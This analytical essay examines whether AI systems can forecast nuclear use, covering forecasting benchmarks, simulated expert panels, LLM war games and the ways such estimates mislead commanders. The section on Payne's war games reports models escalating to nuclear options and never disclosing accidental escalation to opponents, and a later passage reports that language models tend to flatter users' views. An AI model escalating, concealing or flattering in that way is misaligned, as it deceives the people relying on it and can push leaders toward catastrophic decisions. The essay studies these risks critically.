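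These results shouldn't be used to correct her 3% upwards. KalshiBench is mostly about sport, politics and entertainment, with only six questions on world affairs, and Nel's prompts contained no news. The models date from late 2025, and later systems have done much better on ForecastBench. The method is still useful. Anyone who sells a tool for forecasting rare events should be able to show how many forecasts below 10% it has made and how often they came true.

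### Forecasting a war in progress

The study by Li and colleagues of the 2026 war with Iran is closer to the analyst's problem than forecasts of sport or share prices are. Its 42 questions covered the war's outbreak, spread to other countries and economic effects, as well as leaders' signals. Each of the five models answered every question once.

Li and colleagues scored the five models by averaging the distance between each forecast and the outcome (1 or 0) and subtracting that average from 1. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, at 0.79, and worst on the spread of the war and on political signals, both at 0.67. Li and colleagues infer that models are better at following material chains of cause and effect, such as a halt in Qatari gas production pushing up prices, than at reading ambiguous intentions.

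This is plausible, and it is bad news for forecasts of nuclear use, which depends on intentions. But the difference is not large, and the economic theme had only nine questions, some of them easy. One asked whether attacks on tankers and refineries could make oil prices significantly more volatile, and most people would have said yes.

A worse problem with the scoring measure is that it rewards exaggeration. Suppose nuclear use has a true chance of 3%. A forecaster who says 3% can expect a score of 0.942, while one who says 0% can expect 0.970. The best strategy under this measure is to report every risk below 50% as zero. The Brier score avoids this flaw by squaring the errors, so forecasters do best on average when they report the probability they actually believe. Li and colleagues recognise that assertive models may look better than they are, and warn against using the scores to rank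 models.

Two of their questions, both set just after the damage to Natanz, show how little we can learn from a single score. One was about nuclear use. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by the time they wrote, so their published scores of 0.85 to 0.97 correspond to forecasts of 3% to 15%. The average score of 0.91 was among the highest in the study. Yet the highest forecast was five times the lowest, and a forecast of 0.01% would have scored higher than all of them.

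The other question was whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. The answer by the cut-off was also no, but the models averaged 0.18, the lowest score for any of the 42 questions. Their scores imply that they gave withdrawal a 66% to 95% chance. The models had the same news for both questions. One interpretation is that they understood nuclear use but misjudged Iranian diplomacy. Another is that they overestimated escalation in both cases, but the error barely lowered their score where the starting probability was low. A 15% forecast for nuclear use could be fifty times too high and still score 0.85.

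All 42 questions also concern the same few weeks of one war. If a model misjudges how determined Washington is to keep fighting, it will get many of them wrong, so they contain much less information than 42 unrelated questions would.

### When answers leak into the test

Li and colleagues chose a war that began after the models' training ended, so that none of them could remember the outcome. This is a good precaution, but later information can also reach the models through the documents they are given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to have only news from before the strikes of 28 February when it was asked whether Iran would retaliate for them. It mentioned in its answer that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases, and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. It then gave retaliation a 95% chance, the highest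 of the five forecasts. A news site had probably updated an old article without changing its date.

Paleka and colleagues had warned about this. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to dates before the award. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Search rankings can also reveal later events. In a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently because today's ranking software reflects later interest.

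Stated training cut-offs are not reliable either. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when a prompt told it that its cut-off was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed the date from earlier reports of a planned visit. Still, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between a model's stated cut-off and the first test question.

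Sometimes a question's presence in a test set reveals its answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions asked in 2021 and keeps only those with known answers. One is whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

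Leakage is a particular problem for nuclear questions because it rules out the obvious way to get more data, which is to test models on past crises. A model could be given only the documents available on 26 October 1962 and asked for the chance of nuclear war, but its training data already includes how that crisis and the others on record ended. Li and colleagues cite work showing that telling models to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably simulate ignorance. Disguising the names might help for an obscure incident, but hardly for the Cuban Missile Crisis. And if the model guesses that the crisis is a real one from the past, it can answer "no nuclear use" every time and be right.

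Choosing the top-ranked forecaster can also mislead. Questions about the same period often depend on the same few events, such as the American election of 2024. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who assumes one result will do very well or very badly on all the questions it affects. Among many competitors, some who assumed the right result will rank above a forecaster who gave honest odds. The same could happen with war. In a year without a major conflict, tools that gave war almost no chance would score slightly better than tools that gave it a substantial one, and a ministry that bought the top-ranked tool that December might get one that underestimates the risk.

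### Simulated expert panels

A better procedure might improve nuclear estimates even if they can't be tested against outcomes. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give separate estimates with reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts can then revise their estimates. A three-round study normally takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the mediator with language models. Each of the five panel members is a model instructed to play someone like a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer.

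Lorenz and Fritz accept that the quantities they care about can't be observed, so they look for tests that any good estimator would have to pass. One such test is accuracy on similar, observable quantities. They took three published tests of how often AI agents complete hacking tasks, hid one success rate at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 on the panel, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' rates.

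They also checked whether the estimates responded to evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three tests, and it rose above 0.9 when they restored the names. The panels were evidently relying on information the models already had about the agents.

This is the best available argument for using simulated panels on questions without known answers. It is fairly good for cyber risk but harder to extend to nuclear use. Each hacking test had between 10 and 23 agents, so the panel could estimate the hidden agent's result from those of similar agents. Even so, the largest calibration error on one test came when the hidden agent was better than all the others and the panel had to extrapolate. An average error of five points is also acceptable for a success rate of 60%, but it is five times the size of a 1% nuclear risk. A high correlation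 doesn't rule out such errors, because a panel whose every estimate was ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

The panels were much worse at describing their own uncertainty. Each member gave a plausible range along with an estimate, and these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz say that nobody should read them as calibrated confidence intervals. An analyst who receives "3%, plausible range 1% to 6%" will probably read it that way anyway and report 6% as the worst case.

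Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts. In a study of AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group of experts by 5 points on average, while two groups of experts differed from each other by nearly 17. Agreement was weaker on the melting of ice sheets. For a high-warming path to 2050, both AI panels put the contribution to sea-level rise at about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. In general, the panels agreed with people on questions near known baselines and diverged from them on questions further away, and few questions are further from a known baseline than nuclear use.

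Five simulated experts also don't provide five separate opinions. In a study of ransomware, changing the character a model played moved its first estimate by 2.4 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 4.8. After a mediator's summary, the characters differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. In the Carnegie workshops, human experts on nuclear escalation disagreed by many orders of magnitude. If a simulated panel converges on 3% after two rounds, the disagreement has disappeared without any new information about China.

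The written reasons may be more useful than the figure. In the ransomware study, both AI panels gave oddly low estimates of the damage from an attack. Their reasoning showed that most members had multiplied the typical ransom by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was about the ransom when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, and the gap largely closed. An analyst could likewise use a panel's reasoning to check whether her question is about the current crisis or about a war that has already started. Confusing the two changed the answer tenfold in the Taiwan example.

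### Testing on smaller events

The remaining option is to test a tool on proxy questions, which are about events that are related to nuclear use but happen more often, such as military alerts, weapons tests and border clashes. ForecastBench already has many of these. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and were typically about whether violence in some region would increase.

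Proxy questions give answers quickly. If events that a tool puts at 10% really happen 20% of the time, an analyst needs about 70 independent questions on average before the evidence favours the higher figure by 20 to 1. She could collect that many in a few months by asking about Chinese military exercises, collisions at sea and airspace closures. If the tool did badly, she could then reject it. Proxies are most useful for this, because there is no good reason to trust a tool on what might follow a naval incident in the Taiwan Strait if it can't forecast the incidents themselves.

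A good record of forecasting clashes doesn't show that a tool can estimate the chance of a clash leading to nuclear use. Suppose the tool gives a 10% chance of a clash between Chinese and American forces within 30 days, and a long record shows that its 10% forecasts can be trusted. If the chance of nuclear use given a clash could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of nuclear use by this route could still be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

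Clashes are a comparatively good proxy because they are often public and lie on a likely path to war, although a small clash can frighten both sides into talking. Alerts are closer to nuclear use, but governments may keep them secret or announce them for effect. A question such as "Will China raise the alert level of its nuclear forces?" may therefore have no reliable answer, and the answer to "Will China announce an alert?" depends partly on the message China wants to send. Nuclear tests are easier to detect, but states carry them out for technical and political reasons that may have little to do with any crisis. North Korea, for example, has tested nuclear weapons repeatedly since 2006 without using one in war.

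Treaty decisions are also public and relevant, and the models' poor forecasts of an Iranian withdrawal suggest that these decisions would be a demanding test. But even if a tool learned to forecast all of these events well, the analyst would still need a probability that a clash leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. There are no real cases from which to estimate it, so she may be tempted to take a figure from a simulation.

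## Can results of simulated crises be read as probabilities?

Of all the simulation results, the analyst is most likely to come across the 95% from Payne's war games. If she used it in place of her 30% for the chance that a war over Taiwan goes nuclear, her overall estimate would rise from 3% to 9.5%. She should first find out what happened in 95% of the games, because news reports and the university's press release describe it differently.

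### How the games worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In one of the seven scenarios, the two states compete for the last accessible deposits of strategic minerals. In another, a state has intelligence that its opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack. The other five are a test of one side's reliability as an ally, a plot to overthrow the government, a standoff like the one over Berlin, and two versions of a contest between a rising power and a declining one.

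Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation and its opponent's credibility. In the second phase, it forecasts the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it chooses a public signal and a private action. These can differ, so a model can announce a conventional attack and launch a nuclear one. Both sides move at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. After each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions at the nuclear levels also had a 5% to 15%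 chance of an "accident", in which the software replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three rungs higher.

### Deadlines and forecasts

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six out of eight with a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. On the last turn of the minerals game, it was behind on territory and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

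The deadline may not explain the whole change, because Payne used different scenarios for the two groups of games. The prompt for the first-strike scenario, which has a deadline, also warns that success requires decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline caused the change. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would show how much of the change is due to the deadline.

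On average, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much. Between 51% and 66% of forecasts fell within 50 points of the actual move, but that is a loose standard at the conventional level, where border incursions (50) and all-out conventional war (100) are 50 points apart.

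The largest forecasting errors came on some of the most consequential moves. Near the end of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), and the accident rule turned them into strategic nuclear war. Depending on the model, 6% to 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

### Two findings of 95%

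*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release from King's College London, has a headline about signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Axios instead reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Both figures come from the paper, and the press release also quotes Payne giving the figure for use.

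| Event | Rungs | Games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side signals | 125 and above | 100% |
| Both sides signal | 125 and above | 95% |
| At least one side reaches the tactical level | 450 and above | 95% |
| At least one side reaches strategic threats | 850 and above | 76% |

In both cases, 95% means 20 of 21 games. The only game without tactical use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. The paper's other tables suggest this was also the only game without mutual signalling.

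Figures from simulated crises are easy to confuse. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a careful commentary by two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, gives the share of games in which at least one side signalled as 95%, when it was 100%.

Even "tactical use in 95% of games" may overstate how many games included a nuclear detonation. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. But Payne's count includes every rung from 450 upwards, and two of those rungs, 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities. A game in which one side jumped straight to such a threat would count even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made strategic threats before any nuclear use, though weapons may have followed later in those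 games. He has published the full results, so anyone can recount them.

The meaning of one figure on responses to nuclear use has also changed in the retelling. Payne (2026), his essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?*, and the Axios report all state that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear strike. But the paper's 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements. For actions at 450 and above, the main text gives 18% and an appendix table gives 14% (four of 28 cases).

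### Why 95% is not a forecast

All 21 games start in a severe crisis, with one side already designated the aggressor. The 95% could therefore be at most a conditional probability, and the condition is much narrower than "a standoff over Taiwan". The prompts also make backing down look disastrous. In the alliance scenario, appearing weak will drive partners to the rival, and in the regime scenario, the leaders will be imprisoned or executed if they lose. The regime prompt also includes the statement that "all options must be considered", despite the nuclear taboo.

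The scoring rewards escalation. In the game that Claude played against itself, one side was almost four points behind after five turns, close to defeat. Two turns later, it threatened the other side's cities while its opponent chose a lesser nuclear threat, and it won outright. Real armies don't regain lost ground that quickly by making a threat. Under another rule, threats against cities gain much less territory until either side has reached the tactical level, which gives players a further reason to escalate to that level. The models didn't see the point values, but they saw the outcomes of earlier turns and could learn from them.

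Long games also push the figure up. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level at most 11% of the time. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, the chance that at least one would do so is

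1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

With five-turn games, the figure would be about 65%. This is only an illustration, because decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but it shows that a model can choose nuclear options fairly rarely and still choose at least one in nearly every game.

The LessWrong critique is mainly about the accident rule. Accidents could only escalate, and they occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, the software escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. Payne reports this clearly, yet he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top rung, which his own data don't support. Any rate of strategic war drawn from these games depends on whether all three cases are counted or only the one that a model chose.

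Finally, language models played both sides. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models and not on the humans who would make decisions in a real crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline.

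### What the sampling error covers

The result of 20 out of 21 games comes from a small sample. If the games were independent draws from a large pool with the same design, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 76% to 99.9%. (The 95% confidence level is a statistical convention, unrelated to Payne's result.) If the true rate were 76%, we would see 20 or more such games out of 21 about one time in 40. If it were 99.9%, seeing even one exception would be about equally rare.

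The interval describes the results Payne might get by running more games with the same models, prompts and rules. It doesn't account for how the results might differ with another scoring system or human players, let alone in a real crisis. Playing 10,000 games would shrink the interval almost to nothing without showing how much any of these changes would matter.

The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because Payne chose the pairings and scenarios. If he had added five more games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with no deadline, and all had stayed below the tactical level like the first, the share of games reaching that level would have fallen from 95% to 77% with no change in the models.

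### Earlier studies

Payne's results follow two well-known studies from 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national security experts. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their answers depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they failed to distinguish meaningfully between kinds of opponent.

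Those models are long out of date, and later work has complicated the finding that language models escalate. In Payne's longer games, where players remember past moves and build reputations, behavior differed greatly between models and within GPT-5.2 itself. GPT-5.2 also looks very different in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, where 15% of its escalation answers were nuclear, although that rate counts single recommendations and not whole games.

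The comparison with human experts is the part of the 2024 work most worth repeating. Payne's study has no human players, so it can't show whether people given the same prompts and scoring would have crossed the nuclear threshold less often. People playing to win might have crossed it nearly as often.

### What such games are good for

Payne doesn't offer the 95% as a forecast. He argues that models can play thousands of games, which would be impractical with people, and that researchers can use the models' written reasoning to study why a crisis escalates. He adds that this works only if researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like humans.

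One of his findings shows why this is useful. After an accident, the affected player received a message saying that the escalation was unintended and suggesting that it consider disclosing this. No model ever told its opponent, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A researcher could add a private hotline to the game and see whether disclosure becomes more common and escalation less common. The result would still be about language models, but it would give researchers a specific idea to test with human players, and the comparison wouldn't depend on the 95% being realistic.

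Keay makes a similar case in his article for RUSI. In his simulations, nuclear first use tends to come when a side is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is in question, and it usually stays limited. Most runs end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, but his rules decide unfinished games on points, so a stalemate was hardly possible. Keay says his own tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to similar conclusions about when first use occurs. This agreement is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the lessons from war games that he supplies to the model.

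Human war games have many of the same limits. Organisers often run them only once or twice, and they too choose the scenario and the rules. Panda and Reddie say that much of the games' value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, so the discussion afterwards is very important. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, advise human players on an adversary's likely responses and analyse the transcripts.

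### From a simulated frequency to an estimate

To estimate the chance of nuclear use over some period, a researcher would need to add up the contributions of different kinds of crisis:

chance of nuclear use ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each w is the chance that a crisis of that kind begins during the period, and each p is the chance that real leaders would then use a nuclear weapon. The sum is a good approximation as long as the total is small. Payne's games measure how often language models reach a certain rung in scenarios that he selected for variety, without regard to how common such crises are, so they provide neither w nor p.

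The choice of scenarios strongly affects the overall rate. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 64% of its 14 tournament games, eight of which had a deadline. Its rates for games with and without a deadline imply that the overall figure would have been about 38% if a quarter of the games had had a deadline, and about 79% if three quarters had. To choose the right mix, a researcher would need to know how often real crises come with a deadline that both sides believe in.

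To connect the models' choices to those of leaders, researchers could next have experienced officials play the same games under the same rules, count only detonations, and measure how far the officials' choices differ from the models'. They could also rerun the games without accidents, with fewer turns, or with a heavy penalty for any nuclear use, and report the whole range of results. If the rate fell from 95% to 20% when the scoring changed, the scoring would explain much of the original rate. Neither test would show how officials in a game differ from leaders in a real crisis.

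Past crises provide a crude check on simulated ones. Payne's states resemble the superpowers around 1960, which went through severe crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. If each crisis had carried a 95% chance of nuclear use, the chance of neither leading to it would have been one in 400. Payne suggests that survivor bias may make the taboo against nuclear use look stronger than it is, but that bias is weak when nuclear use means only a few tactical strikes, so the two crises are good evidence against 95% as a forecast for crises of that kind. They would be little help in checking a simulation that gave 10% or 1%, since the chance of two crises without nuclear use would then be 81% or 98%, respectively.

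## What goes wrong when such an estimate reaches commanders or leaders?

A bad estimate does little harm until someone with authority acts on it. Leaders take such figures seriously when human analysts produce them. In autumn 2022, while Ukrainian troops were pushing the Russian army back, the CIA estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine on nuclear and other global risks. According to other accounts, the figure was conditional on Ukrainian forces encircling the Russian troops around the southern city of Kherson.

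If the chance of encirclement had been 20%, for example, a 50% chance of nuclear use after encirclement would have meant only a 10% overall chance by that route. The Russians withdrew from Kherson in November without being encircled. Nobody can score a conditional forecast when the condition never occurs, so we don't know whether 50% was a good estimate.

Washington still acted on the danger. In October 2022 it encouraged China and India to make clear that they opposed any nuclear use. The Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says* reports that the Biden administration also delayed some weapons for Ukraine and withheld permission for strikes deep inside Russia, and that fear of escalation was a driving factor. The intelligence behind the 50% estimate would have alarmed officials even without a percentage, so it's hard to tell how much the number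 itself mattered.

Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later suggested that a much smaller change would have been enough. He told the Financial Times that "even if the probability went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing is more serious where nuclear weapons are concerned (quoted in Polonska, 2025). An AI tool could easily produce a change of that size by accident. In the study of the 2026 Iran war, five models given the same news put the chance of nuclear use at 3% to 15%, so an office that switched models could see its estimate triple overnight even if the situation had not changed.

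### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a tool raises an alarm whenever it classifies a country's behaviour as preparation for a nuclear attack. It catches 99% of real preparations and errs in only 1% of other cases, which is far better than anyone has shown for a tool of this kind. If real preparations occur in 1 case in 10,000, a million cases look like this:

| | Real preparations | No preparations |
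|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are right. A commander who knows that the tool is "99% accurate" may well assume that only 1% of its alarms are wrong.

Detecting more real preparations hardly makes the alarms more reliable. If a tool caught every real preparation, still only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, because nearly all of them would come from the 999,900 harmless cases. For half its alarms to be correct, its error rate in those cases would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

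The alarm is still useful, since it raises the estimated chance that preparations are really under way about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. That justifies another look at the satellite images. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance to about 50%, but a second alarm from a tool that uses the same reports might add nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If real preparations occurred in 1 case in 100, as they might late in a severe crisis, the same alarm would be right half the time. The commander would need to know which of the two situations she was in, and she can't determine that from the historical record.

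In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed a handful of American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real first strike would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct more than any formal protocol. Petrov would know within minutes whether the missiles were real, but a commander who acts on a 30-day forecast may never find out whether the danger was.

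### When the range includes the threshold

Precautions can themselves be dangerous. Suppose dispersing bombers to more airfields would halve whatever risk of nuclear use already exists, because the other side could no longer destroy them all at once. But it would also frighten the other side, which adds 0.05 percentage points. If the existing risk is p, then:

risk after dispersal = p/2 + 0.05%

Dispersal therefore reduces the total only if p is above 0.1%.

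| Existing risk | Risk after dispersal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | Nearly halves the risk |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | No change |
| 0.001% | 0.0505% | Multiplies the risk by about fifty |

If the existing risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, a commander can't use the estimate to decide whether to disperse the bombers. Estimates from the Carnegie Endowment's experts span a considerably wider range.

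The commander could average over the range, but the result would depend on how she weighted the values. If she treated every power of ten as equally likely, the average would be about 0.14%, and she should disperse the bombers. If she put three-quarters of the weight on values below about 0.03%, the average would fall to 0.08%, and she should leave them where they are. No data show which weighting is better. If her briefing contains only the figure "0.3%", she will probably think the decision is easy.

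### The Chinese ship

An AI error reportedly came close to causing a military operation in 2026, although the error concerned a fact rather than a probability. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

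The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews, which summarised CNN's account, the chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out.

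Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

This account relies entirely on unnamed sources who spoke to one news organisation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

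The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format because trained people have normally weighed the contents, but they could not assume that here. US officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

A false probability would have been harder to catch. The officials who stopped the operation could compare the claim about the cargo with the underlying intelligence, and a boarding party could have opened the containers. If the report had instead given a 12% chance that China would use a nuclear weapon within a month, the officials could have checked that the sources existed and that the question was clear, but not whether the answer should have been 12% or 0.1%.

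### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have found it in aviation, medicine and military work. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right but missed a few events. On those events, students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time, compared with 59% for students with it, who had partly stopped checking the gauges that both groups could see.

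The comparison with nuclear forecasting is imperfect because a gauge gives a clear reading and a crisis doesn't, but that difference may make the problem worse. The students could have caught the mistakes by checking another instrument, while a commander who doubts a 12% estimate has no equally reliable source to check.

A number can also influence people who don't trust it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched it spin, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, although everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A figure from an expensive system with access to classified intelligence would presumably have at least as much influence.

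Experience with AI doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on it. Some studies have found that people with little exposure to AI tend to distrust it, while those with moderate familiarity trust it too much. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to the tools may be less inclined to question them. The Arms Control Association is concerned that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in what they know.

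Language models tend to give answers that match the user's views, so a commander who asks "How likely is it that Beijing is about to attack?" may get a higher figure than one who asks whether a routine exercise is under way. If the first commander then treats that figure as independent support for her fears, she is counting her own opinion twice.

Some users spend too long questioning the AI's output. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan that the Carnegie Endowment hosted, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Delay often helps in a nuclear crisis, but not if leaders spend the time arguing about a tool instead of talking to the other side.

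### False precision and lost caveats

*AI In The Line Of Fire* contains a fictional scene in which an AI called Prometheus advises a president to carry out a demonstration strike with a tactical nuclear weapon. Prometheus gives the strike "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and puts the escalation risk at 14.2%. The Intelligence Director is impressed by its resolution.

Researchers would need results from about 1.9 million comparable crises to show from outcomes alone, with 95% confidence, that 14.2% was right to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Yet readers tend to take the decimal place as a sign of careful measurement. Rounding to "about 15%" would help a little, but even that implies too much precision if the real range runs from 0.1% to 30%.

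Caveats often disappear as a figure passes from one person to the next. In an invented example, the analyst working on the Taiwan question writes "3% within 30 days, low confidence, five runs between 0.5% and 5%, news up to Monday". The watch officer has only one line for it in the morning summary and writes "AI assessment: 3% chance of nuclear use". Someone preparing slides remembers last week's figure of 1%, which came from a different model, and adds "risk has tripled". Nobody has lied, but the commander now believes in a trend that the two figures don't support.

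Human estimates also get reported without their conditions. The Bulletin's account of the 50% figure for Ukraine leaves out the condition about encirclement at Kherson, so a reader would take the figure as the overall chance of nuclear use that autumn.

A lost caveat can be deadly even when no probability estimate is involved. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found two central failures. An intelligence analyst's warning didn't reach the people who needed it, and computer systems didn't exchange information. The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war, but the reported findings don't show that AI caused the mistake.

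### Speed

AI tools can update a forecast every hour, which sounds like an advantage in a crisis. But frequent updates also create more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose a headquarters has decided to raise its alert level if the estimate ever goes above 5%, and random variation alone has a 1% chance of pushing any single reading over that line. With one reading a day, the chance of at least one false crossing in 30 days is

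1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

With hourly readings, there are 720 chances instead of 30, so a false crossing is almost certain, and the headquarters should expect about seven. This assumes that errors are independent from hour to hour. In practice, an error caused by a misleading article would last for several readings, so false crossings would be fewer but longer, and would look more convincing.

People then have less time to check each change. Several of CNN's sources said analysts were under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster, and one said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In the case of the Chinese ship, officials made the decisive check only after aircraft had taken off.

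Speed is a special problem if both sides use such tools. If one government moves forces within an hour of a change in its estimate, the other has little time to explain a misunderstanding. Slow diplomatic channels have prevented some wars partly by giving leaders time to change their minds, as Kennedy did about air strikes on Cuba.

### Accurate numbers and human judgement

Better estimates wouldn't solve all of these problems. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that even accurate information can lead people to make bad decisions about nuclear weapons. Their evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026).

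Participants in one experiment read about an imaginary ground war against Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major Iranian city would end the war sooner, with no further American military deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second. The researchers attribute the small drop in support, despite twenty times as many deaths, to "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people suffering.

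The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, so the comparison made people notice the difference. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, nearly all of it for the strike that would kill 100,000, because that strike looked moderate next to the larger one.

Something similar could happen with probabilities. If a tool lists three military options with escalation risks of 2%, 9% and 15%, the first looks safe, although a leader who saw it alone might refuse to take a 2% chance of nuclear war. This has not been established, since the experiments varied deaths rather than probabilities, and the participants were members of the public who were not making decisions in a real war. Still, the way the options were presented changed which ones participants supported, even though they had correct casualty figures.

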